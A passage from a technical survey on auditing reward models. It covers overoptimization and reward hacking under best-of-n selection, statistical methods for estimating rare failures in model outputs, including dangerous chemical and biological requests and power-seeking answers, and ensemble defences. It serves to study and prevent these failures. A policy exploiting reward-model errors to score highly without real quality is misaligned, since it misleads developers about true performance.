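*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* adds that some ranking mistakes can speed up training. In its simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at first, training on the true reward concentrates the policy on that response and then stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best response. Rank accuracy would count this score as an error. The simulations use a very simple policy with exact gradients, so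 they show that such errors exist but not how often they occur in RLHF.

### Predicting overoptimization itself

Nearly all of these figures describe policies at a single stopping point, as does Zang and colleagues' correlation of −0.881 for their degradation statistic. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, so their results omit any decline after that checkpoint.

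Wen and colleagues did examine overoptimization for best-of-n. They began with the same simple case as Gao and colleagues, in which true reward and independent noise are both normal. Accuracy then determines how much true reward each extra point of proxy reward brings. They solved the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form:

true reward gained per point of proxy reward = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

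An accuracy of 75% gives 0.5 points, and 90% gives 0.9. If real errors were like this, an auditor would need to know only rank accuracy, and true reward would never fall. Some of the measured pairs were far from this curve. With one reward model as the gold standard, gold reward barely fell under any proxy as n grew, but with another it fell noticeably under nearly all of them, including proxies of similar accuracy. This is direct evidence that equally accurate proxies can be overoptimized to different degrees, although the paper shows this in example curves and does not measure how common it is.

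In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 public reward models using best-of-n selection up to n = 1,024 on 500 competition mathematics problems. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results for each reward model and for a gold standard. They then summarized each reward model's curve as one number, γ, which is the area between its curve and the gold curve divided by the area under the gold curve. A reward model that matches the gold standard at every n has a γ of 0.

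Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimization, but it measures the whole shortfall and not just a decline. A reward model whose curve rises all the way, but well below the gold curve, also gets a high γ. They found that γ correlated strongly with best-of-64 results, which is unsurprising because it comes from the same kind of selection. Its correlation with PPO results is more informative, with an r² above 0.7. (The r² is the square of the Pearson correlation.)

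Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 generated responses, so they looked for a benchmark that could predict it with less computation. They compared 16 designs, and the table shows how well seven of them tracked γ for two policies, with actual correctness as the gold standard.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring rule | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
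| Human-written | Unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | Must beat all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
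| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | All right ones must beat all wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average over the nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, which predicted almost nothing about the results of optimization. Humans wrote the correct solutions, which averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of GPT-4o's rewrites of them. The wrong solutions came from an unaligned GPT-4 that tended to be wordy, so a reward model could get many pairs right by preferring short answers. Using the rewrites and drawing the wrong solutions from varied models removed most of this problem.

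These results support average-case audits more than the paper's framing suggests. Every design in the table produces an average over a fixed test set, and the last one is ordinary rank accuracy on several pairs per problem. For these reward models, a well-designed average explained most of the variation in γ up to n = 1,024. Badly chosen pairs may therefore explain much of the poor record of accuracy benchmarks. But γ gives little weight to a fault that appears only near the largest n, so a benchmark that predicts γ well could still miss a late downturn.

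Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark solely to track γ. The strict rule, under which every right solution must score higher than every wrong one, tracked γ best, but the averaged rule was more closely related to PPO results. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while the best design for PPO had more than 0.83. They compare this to Goodhart's law and suggest that γ depends on the optimization method used to measure it. With only 14 reward models, though, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

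Their recommended design also did fairly well outside mathematics, in a smaller test with nine reward models and best-of-16 selection. It predicted programming results better than either RewardBench or RM-Bench. On safety, its Spearman correlation was above 0.6, although a language model judged the outcomes and the r² was not significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results, so a developer who picked its top scorer would probably have chosen one of the worse reward models for safety.

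## Estimating a tail from a finite sample

A well-designed average can predict how reward models perform at the search budgets tested so far, but a fault that affects one response in 10,000 will probably not appear in a test set of ordinary size. To learn about such faults, an auditor must either look harder where they would occur or extrapolate from less extreme cases. Researchers have developed both kinds of methods to estimate how often language models produce rare harmful or faulty outputs. Most of the statistics also applies to reward models, with some changes.

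### Counting failures

Suppose an auditor labels m randomly chosen responses and finds no failures. If failures occur at rate p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/m, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/m.

A sample with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes two versions of a model that typically produce no failures in 2,000 attempts each. The limit is then 0.15% for both, although a few hundred thousand attempts showed that one fails less often than the other. Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it, because the relative standard error of a count is about one over the square root of the number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures,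 or a million attempts if one in 10,000 fails.

A random sample needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of including even one from the top thousandth of scores. But an auditor can use the reward model's scores to find the top responses directly, and scoring a response takes much less effort than labelling it. If the auditor scores 60,000 responses to a prompt, labels only the 60 highest and finds no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the top thousandth are bad. Five good labels would be enough to reject the possibility that half are bad, because five labels would then all be good only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

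The 3/m limit assumes independent cases. If 3,000 responses come from 100 prompts, and a fault affects every response to certain prompts, the sample has only 100 independent cases. Up to 3% of prompts could still have the fault.

### The Hill estimator

Extrapolation uses the largest observed values to infer how quickly the tail thins out. The Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, does this for power-law tails, where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x^α. In such a tail, the logarithm of the ratio between a value and a threshold below it has a mean of 1/α, which is the shape parameter ξ. The estimator averages these logarithms over the k largest values and uses the next largest as the threshold:

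ξ ≈ (1/k) × [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)]

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 errors, the six largest are 40, 24, 18, 15, 12 and 10. With k = 5, the ratios of the top five to the sixth are 4, 2.4, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, and their logarithms average 0.69, which is the estimate of ξ. Five errors in 1,000 exceed 10. One in 100,000 is 500 times rarer, so the estimated level that one error in 100,000 exceeds is 10 × 500^0.69, or about 720. With k = 2, the threshold is 18, the estimate of ξ falls to 0.54, and the estimated level is only about 320.

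Neither choice of k is clearly right. The standard error is roughly ξ/√k, so a small k gives a noisy estimate (0.69 ± 0.31 for k = 5). A large k includes values from the body of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. Statisticians usually plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it is stable, but there may not be one.

The estimator also gives a positive answer for light tails. For the top 50 of 1,000 exponential errors, it averages about 0.26, which would suggest a power law with an exponent of about 4. And it depends on where zero is. Adding 100 to each of the six errors above would lower the estimate from 0.69 to 0.10. Because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, a Hill estimate from raw scores means very little. (Best-of-Tails, a selection method that uses Hill estimates, rescales the scores first.)

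### Fitting a curve above a threshold

A generalized Pareto fit avoids both of these problems. The auditor chooses a threshold u, subtracts it from every larger value, and finds the shape ξ and scale σ that make these excesses most probable. The estimated tail is then

P(X > x) = (share of values above u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Adding a constant to every value no longer matters if the threshold moves with it, and ξ can be zero or negative.

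Extrapolation is still unreliable. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 errors exceed a threshold of 4 and that σ is 1. The chance of an error above 14 is about 1 in 5,000 if ξ is 0.2 and 2 in a million if ξ is 0. If ξ is −0.1, such an error is impossible. With 50 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so we could hardly distinguish these cases from the data. Lowering the threshold would provide more excesses, but the generalized Pareto form is accurate only above a high enough threshold.

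### The Gumbel-tail method

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates across queries instead of across errors. A developer tests a language model on m queries and uses the results to forecast how risky the riskiest query will be among the much larger number, n, expected after release.

1. For each test query, estimate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a sampled response shows the behaviour in question. A query with p = 0.01 looks safe in most single trials, but p still shows how close it comes to causing a failure.
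2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.93, and 0.5 becomes 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can't be impossible.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate S, the share of all queries that score at least as high. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b by least squares.
4. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.)

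For example, suppose the fitted line gives a score of −2 at one query in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast probability is 6.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 19% for the riskiest of 100,000.

The line comes from extreme value theory. If the largest scores follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, then S is close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) at high scores, so log S is approximately linear in ψ.

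Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four Claude models. The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method, which extrapolates from the ten highest scores, with a log-normal method, which fits a normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of all the scores.

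| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Reduction in error from using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of more than 2,000. The last row suggests that the log-normal method's main problem was the shape of its curve, which more data doesn't correct.

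The advantage over averages didn't hold in every test. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average errors were only 0.06 and 0.12 powers of ten. When Jones and colleagues combined the model's answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

### When the line bends

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out two assumptions that the forecast depends on. The line must stay straight beyond the sample, and the test queries must include the kinds that will produce the highest scores after release.

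A Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line. Normally distributed scores have this limit, but their tail keeps bending. One score in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is more than 3.09. A straight line through these points puts the one-in-a-million level at 5.38. The true level is 4.75, and only about one score in 27 million exceeds 5.38. The effect of the bend shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that it may still matter at the sample sizes they use. Heavier tails can bend the other way, which makes the forecast too low.

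The line-fitting step also introduces bias. It estimates that a share 1/(m + 1) of queries would reach the highest of m scores. On a logarithmic scale, the true share is smaller on average, so the forecasts tend to be too high. This may be why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

On real user prompts, the errors went the other way. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the actual highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

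A rare kind of prompt can cause underestimates like this. If one prompt in a hundred million leads a model to comply with a dangerous request, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. When common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better formula can't improve the estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself so that its highest scores lie closer to the line used for the forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error on new cases by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could try the same with a reward model, but a policy that searches for high scores is a harsher test than randomly drawn new prompts.

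### Importance sampling

Another approach is to produce the rare events deliberately and then correct for having done so. In *importance sampling*, the auditor draws responses from a second model, the *proposal*, which fails more often than the target model. Each failure gets a weight, which is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. With k draws,

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × (sum of the weights of all failures)

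If the target fails once in 10,000 responses and every failure is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal, the proposal fails once in ten. Then 1,000 draws from the proposal produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about a million draws to be as precise.

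Real weights vary, so the savings are smaller. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used modified versions of the target models as proposals and matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 draws. But their direct estimates came from 10,000 samples per query, which would contain only about one failure at that rate. They also excluded queries for which direct sampling found no failures. The comparison therefore can't confirm the method's accuracy for much rarer failures.

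Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If half of the target's failures take a form that the proposal almost never produces, a typical run will give half the true rate, and the shortfall will not be detectable from the sample. In Reichherzer and colleagues' tests on computer code, reweighting was the more accurate method for short expressions, where failures took a single form, but its estimates were sometimes far off for longer functions, where failures took several forms.

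One alternative is to measure the failure rate in an altered model where failures are common, then extrapolate the logarithm of that rate linearly back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled responses, but it assumes that the slope is the same where failures are rare as where they are common.

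Neither approach is always better. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat extrapolation from a model's internal activations, and that both beat direct sampling. But for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no example at all and returns an estimate of zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also show that the best estimator depends on how much each kind of error matters. Their method did better in most tests when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more. An auditor choosing a cap on the search budget also has to decide how to weigh underestimates against overestimates.

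### Reaching the tail in stages

Angell and colleagues need access to a model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. They express a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(severe, given the last level)

The method draws 1,000 prompts from a specified distribution, measures how severe the behaviour is in each response, and sets level 1 at the lowest severity among the worst 100. It then makes small random changes to those 100 prompts, under a rule that preserves the prompts' relative probabilities, and rejects any change that lowers the severity below level 1. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, all at level 1 or above, and the process repeats.

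In one test, the severe event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Qwen3-14B. After two levels, 39% of the prompts produced one, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.39%. This took 2,800 evaluations. Direct sampling would have found about 11 cases with the same number, so the gain at this rate was modest. The gain grows for rarer events, because each extra factor of ten in rarity requires only 900 more evaluations.

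Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four settings. In all four, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, but they don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. Changing the distribution of prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so they present the figures as controlled comparisons and not as rates to expect in deployment. The method also needs near misses, because the intermediate levels can't lead the search toward a fault that appears suddenly, with no milder version.

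### What no sample can rule out

All of these methods can fail because rare errors may be missing from the sample. Take two reward models, one with normal errors and one whose errors are the same except that one in 10,000 comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. In 74% of samples of 3,000 labelled responses from the second model, none of the rare errors appear, and the sample could just as well have come from the first. Any calculation based on such a sample gives the same answer whichever model produced it. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% can therefore detect the rare errors in at most 31% of samples.

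A sample of 30,000 would include at least one of these rare errors 95% of the time, but would usually miss errors a tenth as common. A best-of-n curve may also decline beyond the largest n measured, so Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve past the number of responses in the pool used to measure it.

At smaller budgets, counting failures in a random sample does bound how often best-of-n returns them. If a kind of failure never appears in m random responses, its rate is below 3/m with 95% confidence, and best-of-n returns it at most about 3n/m of the time. With m = 3,000, this bound is 1.6% at n = 16 and 6.4% at n = 64, but at n = 1,000 it is 100% and therefore uninformative.

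Even this guarantee applies only to responses from the distribution that the auditor sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues found that just rewording a query, without changing its meaning, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

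### Applying the methods to reward models

To use these methods on a reward model, an auditor needs labels of true quality. The studies above directly measured the quantity of concern, such as the probability of a harmful response. But an auditor can learn little about the tail of a reward model's errors from the tail of its scores.

The labels must also be accurate enough for the failure rate being estimated. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of good responses, a true failure rate of 0.1% will look like 1.1%. Labels from another language model may be less accurate among the top-scoring responses, because that model may overrate the same features as the reward model.

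The auditor also has to separate the tail within each prompt from the tail across prompts, because scores on different prompts can have different baselines. If one prompt's scores centre on 10 and another's on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, the highest pooled scores will all come from the first prompt, and the auditor will learn nothing from them about the best-scoring responses to the second. Gui and colleagues therefore rank responses within each prompt before averaging across prompts.

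An average across prompts can still hide a few prompts where selection fails badly. To look for these, an auditor could adapt the Gumbel-tail method by replacing the elicitation probability with the probability that best-of-n returns a bad response to a given prompt. Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts would then forecast how often best-of-n will return a bad response to the worst prompt in a much larger set, at the same n. It would not forecast the effect of a larger n, which depends on the tail within each prompt.

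This would take many labels, but the auditor can use the scores to reduce the number. With 256 stored responses to a prompt, the winner of a best-of-64 draw is among the 16 highest scorers about 99% of the time. For 1,000 prompts, the auditor could label only those top 16 responses per prompt, or 16,000 responses instead of 256,000.

An auditor could go further into the tail within a prompt by using the reward model's score as the severity measure in staged sampling, then labeling a few dozen of the responses that reach the highest level. The auditor would need a way to alter responses while preserving their relative probabilities under the base policy. This is harder for long responses than for Eshra and colleagues' prompts, which they generate from short lists of random numbers.

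Importance sampling could sample from a policy trained against the reward model, which may produce overrated responses often. Weighting the samples would give an estimate of how often the base policy produces such responses, and that rate would indicate the n at which best-of-n starts to find them. After training has moved the policy by 30 nats, though, typical weights would be around 10⁻¹³ and would vary enormously, so an early version of the policy would be a better choice. Even an exact rate under the base policy would not show how often reinforcement learning will produce the same failure, because training changes the distribution of responses.

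## Audits of the top-scoring responses, and how they compare with accuracy

An auditor can label the highest-scoring responses to check whether they are good. Gui and colleagues built such an audit and compared it with rank accuracy on public data. Both methods predicted very well where best-of-n needed a limit, and the difference between them was within the margin of error.

### Tail excess as an audit

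The audit needs a stored pool of responses, which had 32 per prompt in the main test.

1. Score the responses and rank them separately for each prompt.
2. Label the true quality of every response, for example by running a program against tests.
3. For each prompt, take the average true reward of the four top-ranked responses and subtract the average of all 32. The mean of these differences over the prompts is the *tail excess*.
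4. Do this for half of the prompts. If the tail excess is negative, limit n to whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 gives the highest true reward on that half. Otherwise, leave n at 32.
5. Measure what the limit gains on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

If 50% of all responses are right but only 42% of those in the top four by score are, the tail excess is −0.08. Checking the chosen limit on the second half of the prompts guards against luck, because the best of eight limits on the first half will tend to look better than it really is.

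Step 4 requires no new sampling. If best-of-n draws n of the 32 stored responses without replacement, the response ranked jth from the bottom wins with probability

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(32, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top response wins half the time at n = 16 and every time at n = 32. The top four supply 70% of the winners at n = 8, so tail excess is most informative about budgets near 8.

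An audit of the top-scoring responses can miss a fault that affects only the top one. Suppose that response is 0.2 worse than the prompt's average and the next three are each 0.1 better. The tail excess, averaged over these four responses, is then +0.025, so the audit sets no limit, even though best-of-32 does worse than picking a response at random. The same labels can be used to compute the whole best-of-n curve, which would show the problem.

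### The test on public data

The responses came from the data that Frick and colleagues released with their study of reward model metrics. Four language models answered about 500 prompts in each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, following precise instructions, and short programming problems from MBPP+. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model.

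Tail excess was negative in six of the 65, all of them on MBPP+.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
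| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

In these six combinations, the limit raised held-out accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The gains for Eurus, Nemotron, InternLM2-7B and Starling remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. A soft version of best-of-n, which picks responses at random but favours higher-ranked ones, gained the same 9.2 points once its strength was tuned on the other half of the data.

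Gui and colleagues also ran a scorer that measures only length. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the audit can detect failures on tasks other than programming.

The wrong programs that reached the top four were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and were more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include a description of it. These reward models may have given higher scores to programs that looked good, though the comparison can't establish the cause.

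### Rank accuracy did almost as well

Each half of each combination served once as the test half, which gave 130 tests. In nine of them, the limit chosen on the other half clearly helped. Gui and colleagues then used the ROC AUC to measure how well different statistics predicted these nine. The ROC AUC is the probability that a statistic assigns more risk to a randomly chosen one of the nine than to a randomly chosen one of the other tests, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

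Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and rank accuracy had 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042. Of the 1,089 pairs formed by nine positive and 121 negative cases, tail excess misordered about 19 and rank accuracy about 30. Average precision, a stricter measure when positive cases are rare, was 0.825 for tail excess and 0.747 for rank accuracy, and the interval for that difference also includes zero.

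This result counts against the simple claim that averages can't detect the failures that matter. All six reward models in the table had rank accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54 on MBPP+, close to guessing or worse, so a developer who had measured rank accuracy on these responses would have had ample warning.

Eight of the nine positive cases came from MBPP+, and a rule that flagged all the programming cases and no others would have had an AUC of about 0.87. Both halves of a combination could also count as positive, so the nine cases may represent as few as five combinations. The test is also weaker evidence about rarer faults, because at n = 32 a fault in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result by at most 3% of the range of true reward. A reward model that ranks ordinary responses well but fails at the top would have looked fine in this test. Such reward models may be rare, or 32 responses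 may be too few to expose them. The data don't show which explanation is right, so they don't establish that rank accuracy is enough at large n or that tail excess is better.

Every task in the test had an automatic check for correctness, which made labels easy to get. But a developer with such a check could often use it to select responses directly. The audit would be most useful for advice or writing, where each label requires a person or an expensive judge, but nobody has yet tested it on those tasks.

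### What tail excess adds

Rank accuracy determines only how the curve changes from n = 1 to n = 2. In the table, the two reward models with rank accuracy above 0.5 do best at n = 2, and the four below 0.5 do best at n = 1.

An auditor can calculate tail excess for different shares of the top-scoring responses, and each share corresponds to a range of budgets. The top two of 32 responses matter most around n = 16, the top four around n = 8 and the top eight around n = 4. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was −0.014 in the top four but +0.003 in the top eight, so the negative excess was concentrated near the top. When Gui and colleagues used only the top two, the tail excess for one science combination also became negative. The AUC was similar for all three shares, from 0.972 to 0.983.

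Tail excess is also linked mathematically and exactly to the best-of-n result, because it is an average over the calibration curve that determines that result. Gui and colleagues add that tail excess depends only on the order of the scores, but rank accuracy does too.

### Controls on MATH-500

A separate experiment tested how input format affects the top scores. The reward model Tulu-3 8B scored 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. As described earlier, when it saw the answers without the questions, the answers it selected got worse once n passed a small value. Gui and colleagues repeated the test with the usual chat format restored, replacing the question first with the text "[Question omitted]" and then with a question from another problem.

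| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Rank accuracy | Excess in top 1% | Fall from peak to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 0.005 |
| Answer only | 0.581 | −0.031 | 0.060 |
| Omitted question | 0.698 | +0.049 | 0.008 |
| Wrong question | 0.613 | +0.023 | 0.010 |

Only the fall in the answer-only test was larger than chance could easily explain. The missing question can't be the whole cause, since omitting it did little harm when the chat format stayed the same. In the answer-only test, the answer took the place of the user's message, and this change of role may have caused much of the fall. An auditor should therefore format inputs exactly as the developer will during optimization.

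Low rank accuracy did not always lead to a decline. On grade-school mathematics, the same reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.569 without the questions, but accuracy fell only 0.002 from its peak, well within the margin of error.

### Choosing n from labelled data

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, also uses labelled responses, but it solves directly for the best budget. It converts the scores to quantiles and looks for the n at which a slightly larger budget would neither raise nor lower expected true reward:

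∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor multiplying Q(u) is the rate at which the weight on quantile u changes as n grows. It is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10 the boundary is 0.905, so increasing n helps if the gain from putting more weight on roughly the top tenth exceeds the loss from putting less on the rest.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5% of scores. Soft best-of-n with the best strength had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on a larger model's labels. When true reward peaked and then fell, choosing the right setting avoided the decline. The best choice was not to use a proxy that was misleading throughout.

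HedgeTune relies on the claim that expected true reward changes direction at most once, which isn't always true. Its equation can have several solutions. If true reward falls before it rises, a solution can be the worst budget instead of the best. A developer who has the labels can avoid this by calculating expected true reward at every budget. HedgeTune also has no held-out check, so adding the second half of Gui and colleagues' procedure would be useful.

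### Methods that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so several groups have tried to infer the danger from scores alone. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores had an AUC of only 0.355, with an interval from 0.133 to 0.589, so it was no better than guessing. A wide spread may mean that some responses are excellent or that the reward model badly overrates some poor ones.

Yano and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that right answers score higher on average. Their early-stopping rule fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores for one problem and treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule estimates n\*, the number of responses at which the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring right one. It then stops sampling after n\* responses, or after 32 if n\* is smaller.

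With 8,192 draws planned and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 as the reward model, the early-stopping rule used 32% fewer draws and raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it used 28% fewer and accuracy barely changed. The rule was less effective at preventing reward hacking. In the cases that Yano and colleagues class as hacking, accuracy with the Skywork model fell from 15.7% to 4.9% without the rule and to 8.6% with it, so early stopping prevented only about a third of the loss.

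The assumption about the two curves usually held in their data. In 1.4% of cases, correct answers had a lower mean but more spread, and the rule could stop just before more sampling would have helped. But the rule couldn't have prevented any of the six MBPP+ failures, because the best n for those was 1 or 2 and the rule never stops before 32.

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, draws a fixed number of responses and changes how strongly selection favours high scores. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses the Hill estimator to measure how crowded they are near the maximum, which gives a number κ for each prompt. It then calculates

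α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

and picks a response at random with weight (1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), where r is the score and κ₀ and λ are settings. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the top scores. At α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which is much gentler. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 under the first rule, but only 1.8 times as likely under the second. The gentle rule comes from an algorithm that Huang and colleagues designed so that its performance would not degrade as the number of draws grows.

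Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. Best-of-n often improved and then declined, while the gentle rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than the gentle rule and avoided the later decline seen with best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues warn that the method's estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws.

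However, κ describes only the scores. In the main experiments, κ₀ was the median κ across prompts, so about half of the prompts got an α above 1.5 regardless of the reward model's quality. And since even the gentlest rule favours higher scores, Best-of-Tails can't correct a reward model that ranks wrong answers above right ones. Gui and colleagues couldn't test Best-of-Tails on their data because the scores had no known maximum. Their AUC of 0.355 therefore gives reason to doubt methods based on score shape, but it doesn't test Best-of-Tails directly.

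A different kind of method penalizes unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base policy. The network's predictions are less accurate on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score. On grade-school mathematics, this raised best-of-512 accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%.

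Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the response with the smallest prediction error gave 80.3% accuracy. On two other benchmarks, this method did better than the combined score. On BigBench-Hard, the one less like the mathematics problems used to train the network, it was right 22.1% of the time at n = 512, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the reward model alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from preferring typical answers. This works when typical answers are more often right, but it could cause selection to miss the best answer when that answer is unusual. The results also depended heavily on the size of the penalty, which is hard to choose well without some labels.

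### Ensembles and shared errors

A developer can also score each response with several reward models and average the results. If the models make different mistakes, many of them cancel out, and disagreement between the models can be a sign that a score is unreliable. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out how far this protection extends.

Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

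σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

and their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

if the models have no constant differences in their scores. With four models and a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the error variance to 62.5% of σ². Adding more models with the same correlation can never reduce it below 50%. As the correlation rises toward 1, disagreement disappears while the error in the mean score returns to that of a single model, so close agreement can accompany the largest risk.

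An auditor can't detect an error that every reward model shares by analyzing the scores alone. If every model gives a response 3 undeserved points, the scores are the same as if the response really were 3 points better. The auditor needs some outside evidence of quality to tell the two cases apart.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much best-of-n can overstate the quality of the response it selects. If the error in the mean score has variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v ln n), apart from any constant offset. In the example with four models, averaging lowers this limit by 21% at every n. The bound doesn't cover the heavy-tailed errors that would do the most damage.

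In their tests on real reward models, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low because they measured errors against another learned model, and their paper proves that this model's own errors cannot be distinguished from an error that all the others share.

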